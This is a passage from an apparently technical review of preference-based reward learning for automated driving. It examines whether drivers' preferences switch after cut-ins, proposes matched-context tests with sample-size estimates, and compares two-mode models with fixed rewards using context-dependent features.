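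The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that only a very small region of the possible reward functions produces legal driving. Most of the questions were used to find that region, and separating two modes within it would take more. In another study in Bıyık's thesis, ten people each answered 150 ordinary comparisons in a similar driving simulator, and about 70 were enough to learn safe and sensible driving. That study learned a fixed reward with four weights, while the shared starting belief in the 2019 study was based on 100 answers and had to cover 15 unknown numbers.

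This explanation is about the experiment rather than the participants. Yielding and closing the gap can both be legal, so legal driving can include two modes.

The second explanation is that the simulation may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. Basu's thesis also concludes that the study did not capture the emotions that lead people to change their preferences. In the study with 150 comparisons, some people seem not to have treated the simulator like real driving. One participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses to keep up speed.

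A third possibility is that the computer failed to separate modes that did exist, because label switching pulled both estimates towards the same compromise. It would therefore produce nearly equal weights both for a person with one stable preference and for a person with two modes who had given too few answers. In the simulations, the estimated switching weights were still well short of their true values even after 600 queries to error-free users.

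Bıyık's 2022 thesis calls the results on changing preferences "inconclusive", which seems right. The 2019 paper's summary is less careful, saying that the simulations and the user study together show that the framework "can efficiently learn dynamic preferences". If the two modes have nearly equal weights, trajectories planned with them will tend to look alike, so the ratings can't reveal a switch even if there was one.

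The 2019 paper and the two theses all describe the same ten people, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Some of the newest work still does not address switching preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assumes that a person has one true weight vector. *MoPLEx* (2026) learns several sets of preferences from one dataset, but leaves preferences that evolve during a conversation to future research.

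### A matched-context test

A better test would have every participant compare the same pair of clips and would vary only the context shown beforehand. The ego car yields in one clip and closes the gap in the other. Before seeing the pair, each participant is randomly assigned to watch a context clip with either a polite merge or a cut-in. Both context clips end with the cars in the same positions and at the same speeds. If participants choose the yielding clip less often after the cut-in, by more than chance would explain, the context must be the cause.

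The researcher should choose the pair by hand, so that both options are legal and a calm and a competitive person would disagree about them. This avoids spending most of the questions on learning that people dislike crashes. Both clips should also run until the other driver has responded. Otherwise the cut-in might change only what participants expect that driver to do next. (Even a clear effect would leave open whether the participant has switched modes or the reward function lacks a feature for the other driver's behaviour.)

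The test also needs to check whether the cut-in irritated anyone. A separate group could watch the context clips and rate how irritated they felt, so that the question doesn't influence the main participants. If the cut-in irritates people but doesn't change what they choose, that is evidence against the switching account, at least for irritation of that strength. If it irritates nobody, the test has the same problem as the 2019 study.

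Finding a difference between contexts wouldn't show that the two-mode model describes that difference well. To test this, the researcher should fit a fixed reward and the two-mode model to the same answers, then compare how well each predicts answers left out of the fitting. The test needs left-out answers because the two-mode model has three times as many unknowns, so it can usually match the answers used to fit it more closely, even when the extra detail is noise.

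Suppose a participant picks "yield" 80% of the time after a polite merge and 20% after a cut-in, and sees each context equally often. A fixed reward can do no better on this pair than predict 50% every time, so it gets half of the held-out answers right, with an average prediction loss of 0.69. A two-mode model that has learned how her reward changes with context gets 80% right, with a loss of 0.50. If she doesn't switch, the fixed reward should do at least as well as the two-mode model. It would also help to test a two-mode model whose shares don't depend on context. If it does as well as the full model, the switching rule hasn't improved the predictions.

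Researchers in this field already use held-out answers. Bıyık had participants train a robot to serve drinks by placing a slider between two trajectories, then scored the learned rewards on ten more questions chosen at random. Myers and colleagues kept ten rankings for evaluation in each of their two studies. Researchers have also fitted rival models to answers from different conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* collected preferences under several conditions, some meant to make people judge by partial return and some by regret, and used both models to learn reward functions from each set.

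Both models should learn from the same questions, and neither should be used to select them. Questions selected to be most informative for a two-mode model may leave out those needed to learn a fixed reward. Bıyık also points out that it is unrealistic to assume we know how many modes one person has. He suggests trying several numbers and keeping the simplest model that performs reasonably well, but says this rules out active selection, which relies on a fixed number of modes. That limitation matters little for a test comparing one mode with two, because the test should not use active selection anyway.

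A better test could keep the ratings and add a trajectory planned with the fixed reward. If preferences switch as proposed, people should rate the calm mode's trajectory highest after a polite merge and the competitive mode's highest after a cut-in, with the fixed reward's trajectory second in both cases.

### How many answers would it take?

Suppose each participant answers only once. If people pick "yield" with probability p₁ in one context and p₂ in the other, a standard approximation for the number of answers needed in each context is

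n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that if the context has no effect, the test will give a false positive 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| "Yield" in one context | "Yield" in the other | Answers per context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 7 |
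| 0.70 | 0.30 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 95 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 385 |

The motorway example, with 0.80 and 0.20, is therefore an easy case, but 7 answers per context are too few. The formula treats the observed rates as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for so few answers. Fisher's exact test doesn't rely on that approximation, and with it 7 answers per context give only about 45% power, while 12 give 80%.

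The easy case also assumes that everybody reacts, but the 2019 hypothesis was only that some people do. If one person in four goes from 0.80 to 0.20 after a cut-in and the others stay at 0.80, the average falls only to 0.65. Detecting that drop takes about 136 answers per context.

Collecting these answers by asking a few people many times can produce a false positive if the test ignores that answers from one person resemble each other. Suppose ten people take part. Five are cautious and pick "yield" 90% of the time, and the other five pick it 10% of the time, whatever the context. Each person sees only one context and answers 77 times, so five people per context give the required 385 answers. The most even split puts three cautious people in one group and two in the other, which makes the expected rates 58% and 42%. This difference will almost always be significant in a test that treats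 all the answers as independent, although the context had no effect on anyone.

If every participant sees both contexts, each person's general tendency to yield cancels out of the comparison. People can still differ in how they react to a cut-in, so the analysis should include both kinds of difference. A common choice is a logistic model with individual effects:

log-odds of "yield" for person i = aᵢ + bᵢ × c

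where c is 0 after a polite merge and 1 after a cut-in. The number aᵢ describes how readily the person yields in general, and bᵢ how much a cut-in changes this. For someone who goes from 0.80 to 0.20, aᵢ is 1.39 and bᵢ is −2.77. The model estimates the average of each number across people and how widely it varies.

The variation in bᵢ matters as much as the average. If half of the participants become competitive after a cut-in and the other half become more cautious, the average effect could be zero even though everyone switches. Pooling their answers would then make it look as if context made no difference. To estimate the variation, the researcher needs many people as well as repeated answers from each. Asking ten people more questions would make the estimates for those ten more precise, but it wouldn't show how common switching is in general.

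Participants who are asked the same question repeatedly may remember their last answer and repeat it to be consistent, so the researcher should mix in other questions and vary details such as the colours of the cars. Irritation from one cut-in may also last into the next polite merge, which would make the two contexts look more alike than they are. Randomising the order and adding breaks would help. Neither effect can influence a participant's first answer, so the researcher can also analyse the first answers separately, using the sample sizes in the table.

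## Do people want different driving after others have been aggressive or cooperative?

Nobody seems to have published a matched-context test of whether a cut-in changes what a passenger wants, so the available evidence is less direct. Most of it concerns how people drive after someone has provoked them, which is only a rough guide to how they want to be driven or how they answer comparisons. A person who tailgates the driver who cut her off may not want her automated car to do the same. The clip she picks in a study may differ both from how she drives and from how she wants to be driven, because watching a video puts her in no danger and saves her no time.

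### How people drive after a provocation

Shinar (1998), in *Aggressive driving*, explained aggressive driving as a reaction to frustration and distinguished two forms. With instrumental aggression, the driver gets ahead in ways that make things worse for other people, for example by weaving through traffic. With hostile aggression, she takes her frustration out on whoever caused it, for example by cursing at them. Closing the gap on a merging driver could be either, since it saves time and keeps the other driver out.

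The best evidence that anger changes driving comes from simulators. *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance* (Roidl, Siebert and colleagues, 2013) describes two experiments, one that used short film clips to try to induce emotions and one that used provoking events in the simulated traffic. In both, the participants who felt angrier drove faster and accelerated harder. The comparison is partly between different kinds of people, since highly motivated male drivers drove that way whatever their emotional state. Still, the film result suggests that anger can affect driving even when no other driver has caused it.

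In another simulator study, *Emotional states of drivers and the impact on speed, acceleration and traffic violations* (2014), Roidl, Frehse and Höger found that angry participants were still driving faster two kilometres after the event that had angered them. Driving that far at 100 kilometres per hour takes 72 seconds, long enough for a dozen short clips. The 2019 reward-dynamics model, as implemented, can't represent anger that lasts this long.

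According to Bicycle Network, researchers at the University of Warwick reviewed 34 studies and found that aggressive drivers drove 5.32 kilometres per hour faster than control groups and took more risks, such as changing lanes without indicating. That figure doesn't show how much faster one person drives after another driver cuts in. The review also counted calculated aggression, which drivers use as a means to an end without being angry.

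A driver's reaction depends on why she thinks the other driver acted that way. Open Forum's *Driver aggression*, a commentary on this research, gives the example of a driver who believes someone cut her off on purpose. She is likely to feel justified in honking because she sees it as teaching the other driver a lesson. The same manoeuvre may provoke her less if she thinks it was a mistake.

Other researchers have described situations to people and asked how they would react. In *Interpersonal antecedents of drivers' aggression*, 150 male drivers considered three frustrating situations caused by another driver. The researchers measured whether the men saw that driver as hostile and whether they preferred to react aggressively. Their analysis linked aggressive reactions to irritability and competitiveness. Dukes and colleagues described one driver who changes lanes at high speed and nearly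 hits the participant's car, and another who drives slowly and lets nobody pass. They measured anger and the intention to retaliate separately, which is sensible because an angry driver may not retaliate. Such answers show what people expect or intend to do, but people may behave differently on the road.

Researchers have studied courtesy much less than provocation. In a field experiment in real traffic, *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour* (Mujcic and Leibbrandt, 2018) found that drivers who had just received a courtesy from a stranger were more likely to extend one to somebody else. This gives some support to the idea that a polite merge makes people more willing to yield, but it is one experiment, and it again measured how people drove rather than what driving they wanted.

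### The weight drivers give to each other

On the motorway, whether a driver yields depends partly on how much she cares about the other driver's outcome. Psychologists call this her *social value orientation*. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other driver's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of about 0° and ignores the other driver's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other's. At −45° a driver is competitive, meaning that she wants to do better than the other driver. (The competitive mode in the motorway example is different, since it only gives speed more weight than clearance.)

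Suppose yielding reduces her reward by 2 units and increases the merging driver's by 4. She yields if 4 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which is true for any φ between about 27° and 90°. An egoistic driver would therefore close the gap, while a prosocial one would yield.

Schwarting and colleagues estimated this angle from how drivers moved. They first learned reward functions from recorded traffic. They then computed, for each possible angle, how the cars would move if every driver responded as well as possible to the others. They considered an angle more probable when its predicted path was closer to the real one.

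They applied the method to 92 merges on US Highway 101 and found that merging drivers were more competitive than non-merging drivers (p < 0.002). This suggests that competitiveness depends on the situation, since a driver running out of lane has a good reason to push in. But the comparison is between different drivers, and it doesn't show how either group responds to rudeness.

The estimated angle can also change within a single merge. In one example, both drivers look egoistic at first, and the driver already in the lane leaves too little room for the other to merge. About three seconds later she drops back, and her estimated angle becomes more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, she closes the gap and looks egoistic again.

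Letting the angle change during a merge improved the predictions. Schwarting and colleagues compared their models with a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The best constant angle for each merge reduced the error in predicted positions by 18%, and an angle that could change reduced it by 25%. The changing angle removed about 8% of the error that remained with a constant one.

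This is weak evidence that drivers' preferences change within a few seconds. The estimate becomes prosocial because the driver drops back, so it may only describe her behavior. She may have intended to let the other car in all along and needed time to make room.

The real driver's apparent return to egoism could also be partly an estimation error. The researchers simulated a driver whose true angle was fixed at 80°, yet the estimate was inaccurate and uncertain before the cars began to interact. It then converged on the true value and drifted away again after the merge. When two cars hardly affect each other, their movements provide little evidence of how much one driver cares about the other.

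Schwarting and colleagues also applied the method to left turns across oncoming traffic. However, they simulated the turns and set the drivers' orientations themselves, so the turns show how their planner works but provide no evidence about people.

### A stable preference for reciprocity

A person may treat a rude driver differently without any change of mood. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), the economists Charness and Rabin proposed a model in which she cares less about people who have misbehaved. Her utility is

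U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff

where λ, the weight on the other person's payoff, is

λ = ρr + σs + θq

Here r is 1 if she is better off than the other person, s is 1 if she is worse off, and q is −1 if the other person has misbehaved. Each is 0 otherwise. The fixed numbers ρ, σ and θ describe her preferences. If θ is positive, misbehaviour lowers the weight by θ.

Charness and Rabin estimated these numbers from choices in money games. People who were ahead gave the other player a weight of about 0.42, while people who were behind gave a weight of about 0.02. Misbehaviour by the other player lowered either weight by about 0.11.

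Suppose that in a merge, yielding gives the person a payoff of 8 and the other driver 6, while closing the gap gives her 10 and the other driver 2. As before, yielding lowers her payoff by 2 and raises the other driver's by 4. Her payoff is higher than the other driver's whether or not she yields, so λ is 0.42 after a polite merge and 0.31 after a cut-in.

| What the other driver did | Utility of yielding | Utility of closing the gap |
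|---|---|---|
| Merged politely | 0.58 × 8 + 0.42 × 6 = 7.16 | 0.58 × 10 + 0.42 × 2 = 6.64 |
| Cut in | 0.69 × 8 + 0.31 × 6 = 7.38 | 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 2 = 7.52 |

She yields to the polite driver and closes the gap on the rude one, although ρ, σ and θ are the same in both cases. Her social value orientation angle falls from about 36° with the polite driver to 24° with the rude one, below the 27° needed for yielding.

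The payoffs are invented, and the effect changes her choice only because the two options were already nearly equal. If her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model on this scale, she picks "yield" 63% of the time after a polite merge and 47% after a cut-in. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 150 answers in each context.

In several of the games, a player chose between 400 for each player and a split of 375 for herself and 750 for the other player. When the other player had no say, about half of the participants gave up the 25 units. In another version, the other player had first turned down 550 each, apparently hoping to get 750. Only 7% of participants in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley then gave up the 25 units.

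The other player's generosity had no comparable effect. When that player had passed up an outcome that paid them 725 or more and left the participant with nothing, about 38% of participants made the sacrifice, no more than when the other player had no say. Participants therefore withdrew their help after a selfish move but did not reward a generous one. Few gave up their own payoff to punish the other player, either. When the other player had turned down an equal split, and participants could take 200 while that player got 800, only about one in ten chose to leave both with nothing.

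The estimated weights also suggest that costly punishment should be rare. If a person is behind and the other has misbehaved, λ is about −0.09, so she gains a little from the other's loss. But she would give up one unit of her own only if the other person lost more than about 12. On the motorway, this means she might stop making room for a rude driver, but would rarely slow herself down to punish him or her.

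Participants chose how they would respond before they learned what the other player had done, so their answers didn't depend on anger in the moment. This supports the idea that reciprocity is a stable preference. However, the games were anonymous and played for modest amounts of money, and a driver who has just had to brake hard may react more strongly.

Reciprocity and mood predict different treatment of drivers who have done nothing wrong. In this model, a cut-in lowers only the weight on the driver who cut in. If the person then also refuses to let in a polite driver, mood is the better explanation. Frustration that no other driver caused provides a similar test. Kaysi describes a simulator experiment on aggressive driving in which one of three frustrating events is a green light that starts and ends before the driver reaches the junction. This gives the driver no reason to care less about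 the next person who merges, but it could put her in a worse mood.

The existing evidence points to both reciprocity and mood. Drivers judge whether a cut-in was deliberate, which fits reciprocity. People who felt angry after a film drove faster, and people pass on a stranger's courtesy to somebody else. Both of these findings fit an effect of mood.

### How people want to be driven

In a driving-simulator study, Basu and colleagues found that students preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. This is a reason not to treat how people drive when angry as a guide to what they want as passengers. The gap between the students' own and preferred styles also varied from test to test.

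Two of the four tests involved nearly the same manoeuvre in different traffic. In both, a slow car ahead forced the automated car to change lanes and then merge back. In the second, another car was also approaching fast in the lane the automated car had to enter. Students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own in the second test but not in the first.

However, the available driving styles also changed between the tests. On the researchers' scale, where higher numbers mean more defensive driving, the defensive car scored −0.22 in the first test and 1.33 in the second. A student who wanted a very cautious ride in the first test could get one only if her own recorded driving or another participant's was more cautious than the defensive car. Part of the apparent effect of traffic may therefore come from the choices available. The approaching car also wasn't driving aggressively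 or cooperatively.

Before the study, the students rated how much they varied their driving with road conditions, traffic and the time available, from 1 for always to 7 for not at all. According to Basu, the average answer was 3, so most of them thought they adapted. But many failed to recognise their own driving style. A passenger who says she wants the car to respond to a cut-in as she would may be imagining a calmer response than the one she would actually have.

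Shinar's distinction between instrumental and hostile aggression suggests how a passenger's reaction might differ from a driver's. A passenger who is late still benefits if her car gets ahead, so an instrumental motive could apply to passengers too. A hostile motive may not, because a car that closes the gap on its own gives her less chance to express her anger. But she might find it easier to approve of retaliation she doesn't have to carry out herself. Both reactions are plausible, and studies of drivers can't show which one passengers have.

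Passenger studies usually vary how the automated car drives, and few directly test whether other drivers' behaviour changes what passengers want. Designers would most need a comparison of what passengers want after another driver's rude manoeuvre and after a courteous one, but no passenger study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made it.

### Which clip people pick

The most direct evidence on choices between clips comes from the 2019 user study of ten people, in which Basu and colleagues found no significant dependence on modes. The studies with described situations are structured like a context clip followed by a comparison, since people first learn what another driver did and then say how they would react. But all three situations in *Interpersonal antecedents of drivers' aggression* were frustrating. Without a courteous version of the same scene, we can't tell from the men's answers whether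 the provocation changed their preferences or some of them would have been aggressive anyway.

Only one of the three questions, the one about people's own driving, has good evidence, and that evidence is much stronger for anger than for courtesy. Assuming that passengers want a more competitive car after a cut-in means extrapolating from drivers to passengers. The students preferred a more defensive ride, which suggests that such a car might be more aggressive than its passengers want.

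## Can a fixed reward with better features do the same work?

If a matched-context test found that a person yields less often after a cut-in, her preferences could still be stable. She may always have cared about how the other driver behaved, and her preferences may seem to change only because the designer left that behaviour out of the features.

### Putting the cut-in into the reward

Simply adding a feature that records the cut-in would achieve nothing, because it has the same value in both clips and drops out of the comparison. The cut-in has to change how much the other features count. Let h measure the other driver's recent behaviour, from 0 for a polite merge to 1 for a blatant cut-in. The reward becomes

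R(ξ, h) = w·φ(ξ) + h(u·φ(ξ))

where w contains the weights after a polite merge and u the amount by which a blatant cut-in changes each of them. The weight on each feature now depends on the traffic, but w and u stay the same throughout.

In the motorway example, the two-mode model predicts that she picks "yield" with a probability of 0.80 after a polite merge and 0.20 after a cut-in. The log-odds, calculated before rounding, are 1.42 and −1.42. A fixed reward without modes gives the same predictions with w = (1.78, 4.62) and u = (2.84, −2.84), where the first entry is for speed and the second for clearance. After a polite merge, yielding scores 0.4 × 1.78 + 0.9 × 4.62 = 4.87 and closing the gap scores 3.45, a difference of 1.42. After a cut-in, the weights become (4.62, 1.78) and the difference becomes −1.42.

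The fixed reward is also easier to learn. It is still a weighted sum, now of four features (speed, clearance, and each of them multiplied by h), so the standard methods for a fixed reward apply unchanged, and the computer has no modes to tell apart. With the five driving features of the 2019 study, it has to learn 10 numbers instead of 15.

The measure h can also fade with time, so this reward can represent irritation that outlasts a single clip, which the 2019 model as implemented cannot. If h halves every minute, her chance of yielding rises from 20% just after the cut-in to 50% after one minute and 67% after two.

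The drawback is that the designer has to decide what h measures. It could be the gap the other driver left, whether that driver signalled, or how hard the ego car had to brake. If she is really reacting to whether the cut-in looked deliberate, none of these may capture it. (The economists' reciprocity model has the same structure, since another person's misbehaviour lowers the weight on that person's payoff by a fixed amount.)

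### A test that separates the two accounts

One pair of clips shown in two contexts provides only two choice rates, and either model can match any two rates. To separate the models, the researcher can move the options further apart. Let one clip have d more clearance than the other and d less speed. For the original motorway pair, d is 0.5. After a polite merge, the probability that she picks the clip with more clearance is

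- in the two-mode model: 0.88 × L(4.4d) + 0.12 × L(−4.4d)
- in the feature model: L(2.84d)

where L is the logistic function.

| Difference d | Two-mode model | Feature model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In the two-mode model, the probability levels off at 0.88, the chance that a polite merge leaves her calm. The other 12% of the time she is competitive, and a larger difference makes her more likely to pick the faster clip. In the feature model, she has a single set of weights after a polite merge, so the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows.

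Even at d = 1, the largest difference the 0-to-1 scale allows, the test needs roughly 100 to 140 answers to distinguish 0.87 from 0.94 with a 5% significance level and 80% power. At d = 1.5, fewer than 50 would be enough, but the clips would have to be more extreme than any on the original scale and might no longer look like real driving.

Carelessness could also make the curve level off. If she picked at random on 24% of the questions, the curve would never exceed 0.88 either. But she would then err on 12% of the questions where one clip is both much faster and much safer. The two-mode model predicts almost no errors on those questions, because she prefers the faster, safer clip in both modes.

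Another possibility is that extra clearance stops mattering to her once there is plenty of it. To check this, the researcher can show her the earlier clips A, B and C, which trade clearance for speed in equal steps, all in the same context. Under any fixed reward, however curved, the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. So if she picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, she should pick A over C 94% of the time, whereas the two-mode model predicts 87%.

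Even a curve that levels off wouldn't prove that she has moods. The 12% represents whatever varies between questions and isn't in the features, which could be her mood or whether she is late for work. If the features completely determined her mode, the two-mode model would reduce to the feature model, with w = (1.0, 5.4) and u = (4.4, −4.4). The two models therefore differ mainly in whether they assume the designer can measure everything that changes her choices.

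### Changing how much a feature matters

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, defend the stable-preference view for household robots. A robot arm can pass directly above a stove that is off but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person values safety over efficiency in both cases, and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters for safety, which they call the feature's *saliency*.

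The method learns *calibrated features*. For each ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, a neural network maps the feature's value and the state of the whole scene to an adjusted value between 0 and 1. If the stove is off, every distance should get the same adjusted value. The reward is a function of the adjusted values, and in the experiments it is a weighted sum whose weights don't depend on the context.

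To train the network, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use a new kind of comparison, the *contextual feature query*. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. If the feature is distance from a laptop, for example, one state might show the robot holding an empty mug and the other a full mug dangerously close to the laptop. The Bradley-Terry model links the person's answers to the adjusted values. The computer can learn from these answers that fullness matters, without anyone specifying it. It then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

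The separate questions about each feature are necessary because comparisons between whole clips determine only the product of a feature's weight and its saliency. Suppose speed and clearance both have a weight of 4.62 in the motorway example. If speed counts for only 39% of its usual value after a polite merge, and clearance for only 39% after a cut-in, the reward again predicts 0.80 and 0.20.

But a cut-in probably doesn't work like a hot stove. Heat makes being close to the stove more dangerous, while a cut-in doesn't make 8 metres of clearance any safer. A person might say that her car respects clearance equally well in both contexts and still want it to close the gap on the rude driver. The context would then have changed the trade-off itself, which the method assumes never happens. Consideration for the other driver would be a better feature to calibrate, since its importance could reasonably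 depend on how that driver has behaved.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the stove's heat together with the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The rival methods learned a shared set of features by training on between 1 and 50 other reward functions. Each method used the same number of questions to learn features, either 100 or 300, and then learned ten new reward functions from ordinary comparisons. With calibrated features, learning these functions took a tenth as many comparisons as with the rival methods to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 comparisons.

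The tenfold saving doesn't include the 100 or 300 earlier questions. The advantage was smaller when the context affected all three features of a task instead of one. When it affected only one, the researchers assumed the user could say which, and asked all 100 questions about it. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so the simulations show how well the method works when its central assumption is correct.

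Twelve people then taught the robot how two features should depend on context: its distance from a person while it held a more or less sharp utensil, and its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each. Afterwards, they rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original, and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every trained version above the original, and the 50-answer version above the 25-answer one. Average ratings levelled off after 50 answers.

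Participants also disagreed about what the context should do. For the distance from a person, six wanted broadly the same thing, and the other six wanted five different variations. If reactions to cut-ins differ as much, a designer can't choose one u for everybody.

The study shows that people can answer these questions and that the answers are useful, though it didn't include the rival learning methods. It is weak evidence about traffic because the person, the stove and the laptop stayed in the same place in every scene, and none of them responded to the robot. People also compared single states rather than trajectories, so the method could account for a cut-in only if the state recorded it.

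### Letting the computer find the missing feature

The designer may not know which feature is missing. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used a person's comparisons to train a small neural network that added one feature to four hand-coded ones: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They learned the network and the feature weights together.

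Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives for training and validation, and another 75 pairs for testing. The extra feature improved predictions by between 2% and 21% for everyone except one driver, whose answers were already the easiest to predict from the hand-coded features. The best trajectories for different people were almost identical with the hand-coded features alone, but differed somewhat with the extra feature. Too few features can therefore hide differences between people, and could in principle hide differences between contexts too.

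But the network can build a feature only from the information it receives. At first, Katz and colleagues gave it the distance between the two cars but not their order, so the learned feature couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind. They then added an input that showed whether the distance along the road was growing or shrinking. For the driver they examined, the new feature favoured being ahead, but the extra input didn't have the same effect for everyone.

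A cut-in poses the same problem, because the network scored each moment without any record of earlier ones. The other car also moved from the right lane to the middle lane in exactly the same way in every scene, so even a network with memory couldn't have learned from these answers how people respond to different merges.

Changing the formula instead of the features can also make a reward more flexible. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replace the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. They assume that trajectories with similar features probably have similar rewards, but otherwise allow the reward function to take almost any shape. The computer updates the distribution after each comparison and uses information gain to choose new pairs to compare.

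With a weighted sum, the designer has to multiply h by the other features. A Gaussian process can learn such a combination if h is one of its inputs, so the designer doesn't need to know how a cut-in changes the trade-off. But the designer still has to design the features, and Bıyık and colleagues assume that there are only a few, to keep the computation manageable. A more flexible function also needs more varied questions. If the questions cover only polite merges and blatant cut-ins, the learned reward for anything in between is a guess.

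They also contrast their approach with the 2019 model of reward dynamics, which has only two modes and a linear reward within each. A Gaussian process avoids both limits but is still one fixed reward. For three clips in the same context, the differences in reward must add up just as they do for a weighted sum, so it can't reproduce the levelling off either.

The designer can avoid defining h altogether by giving the computer the history itself. *Preference Transformer* (2023) does this with a transformer, a neural network that relates each element of a sequence to the others. The reward at each time step depends on everything that has happened in the clip so far. Researchers call such a reward *non-Markovian*. A second output of the network gives each step an importance weight, which depends on the whole clip. As *PEARL* (2023) sets out the formula, the probability of choosing clip A is the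 logistic function of

Σ wₜᴬ r(A₁, …, Aₜ) − Σ wₜᴮ r(B₁, …, Bₜ)

where A₁, …, Aₜ are the states and actions up to step t of clip A, r is the learned reward and wₜ is the importance weight. In a clip that begins with the merge, the network could learn to score the same 8-metre gap differently depending on whether the other driver had signalled a few seconds earlier. If the clip begins after the merge, the network has no access to it, so the designer would have to join the context clip to the clips being compared.

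*Preference Transformer* trains its model on real people's comparisons in navigation, locomotion and robot-arm tasks. The results show that history can help predict choices, but not that another agent's conduct does. A network that can use any part of the history can also learn coincidental patterns. If most of the cut-ins in the training clips happen in heavy traffic, it may learn to respond to the traffic instead of the cut-ins.

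### What recent driving systems respond to

Some newer driving systems put the sequence model in the controller and adjust it with a style setting or an instruction, instead of learning a history-dependent reward from comparisons. They adapt to more circumstances than a single set of weights can, but three recent examples do not explicitly measure how considerately another driver has just behaved.

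*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a single number for driving style, from −1 for conservative to 1 for aggressive, which the user sets with a slider. It learns this number from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, but each comparison records which of two actions is more aggressive, not which one somebody prefers. A scoring rule decides which action is more aggressive. It counts speed and throttle as aggressive, and when another vehicle is within 20 metres, it also counts closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane.

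The controller receives the recent movements of the other vehicles, so it could learn to drive differently after a cut-in. However, it learns by imitating people who were told to vary their driving style in a simulator, and nobody asked them what they would want as passengers. The scoring rule also has no term for how the other vehicle came to be so close, so it can give the same score for closing the gap on a polite driver and on a rude one.

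If a cut-in makes the user want more competitive driving, she can move the slider, and the computer doesn't have to infer her mode. But she would have to do this during a merge that may last only a few seconds. Liu and colleagues concede that the same slider value may seem more aggressive to her in one scenario than in another, so she might have to adjust it often. The slider's single number also can't distinguish a wish for more speed from a willingness to leave less clearance.

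*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to context-dependent weights. Its reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. A large language model proposes the weights from a description of the scenario and an instruction from the user, who might say she is in a rush, and experts then review them. The model also proposes related settings, such as the preferred speed and the shortest acceptable time to a collision. The instruction and the scenario description together play the role of h, but the language model and the experts, not the user's choices, determine how they affect the weights.

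The simulated car's speed responded more to instructions when the weights could change. With fixed weights, the car averaged 7.9 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 7.8 under conservative ones, even though its safety and comfort thresholds still changed with the instruction. With adjustable weights, it averaged 7.7 and 6.2. So if the weights can't change, a user who asks for different driving when she is late may hardly notice the effect.

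The scenarios include cut-ins, such as a parked car pulling out in front of the ego car, so the weights can differ between a cut-in and, say, a left turn. But the description doesn't include a measure of whether the other driver was rude or polite. While driving, the system receives the front camera view, the ego car's state, the route, the user's profile and the instruction, but no separate record of what the other cars did earlier.

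Thirty real drivers each filled in a questionnaire and drove 20 simulated scenarios. Wang and colleagues trained the system to imitate 25 of them and kept the other five for testing. Ten evaluators then rated how similar the results were to the drivers' own recordings. For four drivers, two of them from the test group, the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. These ratings are good evidence that the system's driving resembles the drivers' own, but the earlier simulator study suggests that resemblance doesn't show the drivers would like the ride.

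*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a passenger's preferences from her emotions. After two drives of up to a minute each, the system assumes she preferred the one with the higher average emotion score. It then uses Bayes' rule to update her weights on speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness. The weight on collision risk is fixed.

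Motion sickness shows how a feature can explain an apparent change in preference. It builds up during a drive, so a bend that a passenger hardly notices at the start can be unpleasant later. If the features left out sickness, she would seem to switch from wanting speed to wanting comfort. A reward that includes sickness as a feature can explain her earlier and later choices with the same weights. A designer could treat irritation in the same way, as a quantity that rises each time another car cuts in and then fades.

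In Mo and colleagues' planner, other cars matter only through their predicted movements and the risk of a collision, so how politely they drove earlier doesn't change the passenger's weights. The study simulates three passengers and assumes their preferences are fixed. One responds only to speed, another weighs speed against acceleration and sickness, and the third likes speed but reacts very badly once her sickness passes a threshold. Mo and colleagues say that handling preferences that change over time would require a dynamic model or giving less weight to older comparisons.

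Learning improved the average emotion score in seven of nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility to sickness. For the third passenger at her highest susceptibility, however, the average fell from 0.7 to −33, and she passed the sickness threshold in one of four test drives. The system had the right feature, but its weighted sum traded sickness smoothly against speed instead of treating the threshold as a limit. A driver who never lets in anyone who has forced her to brake hard could cause the same problem.

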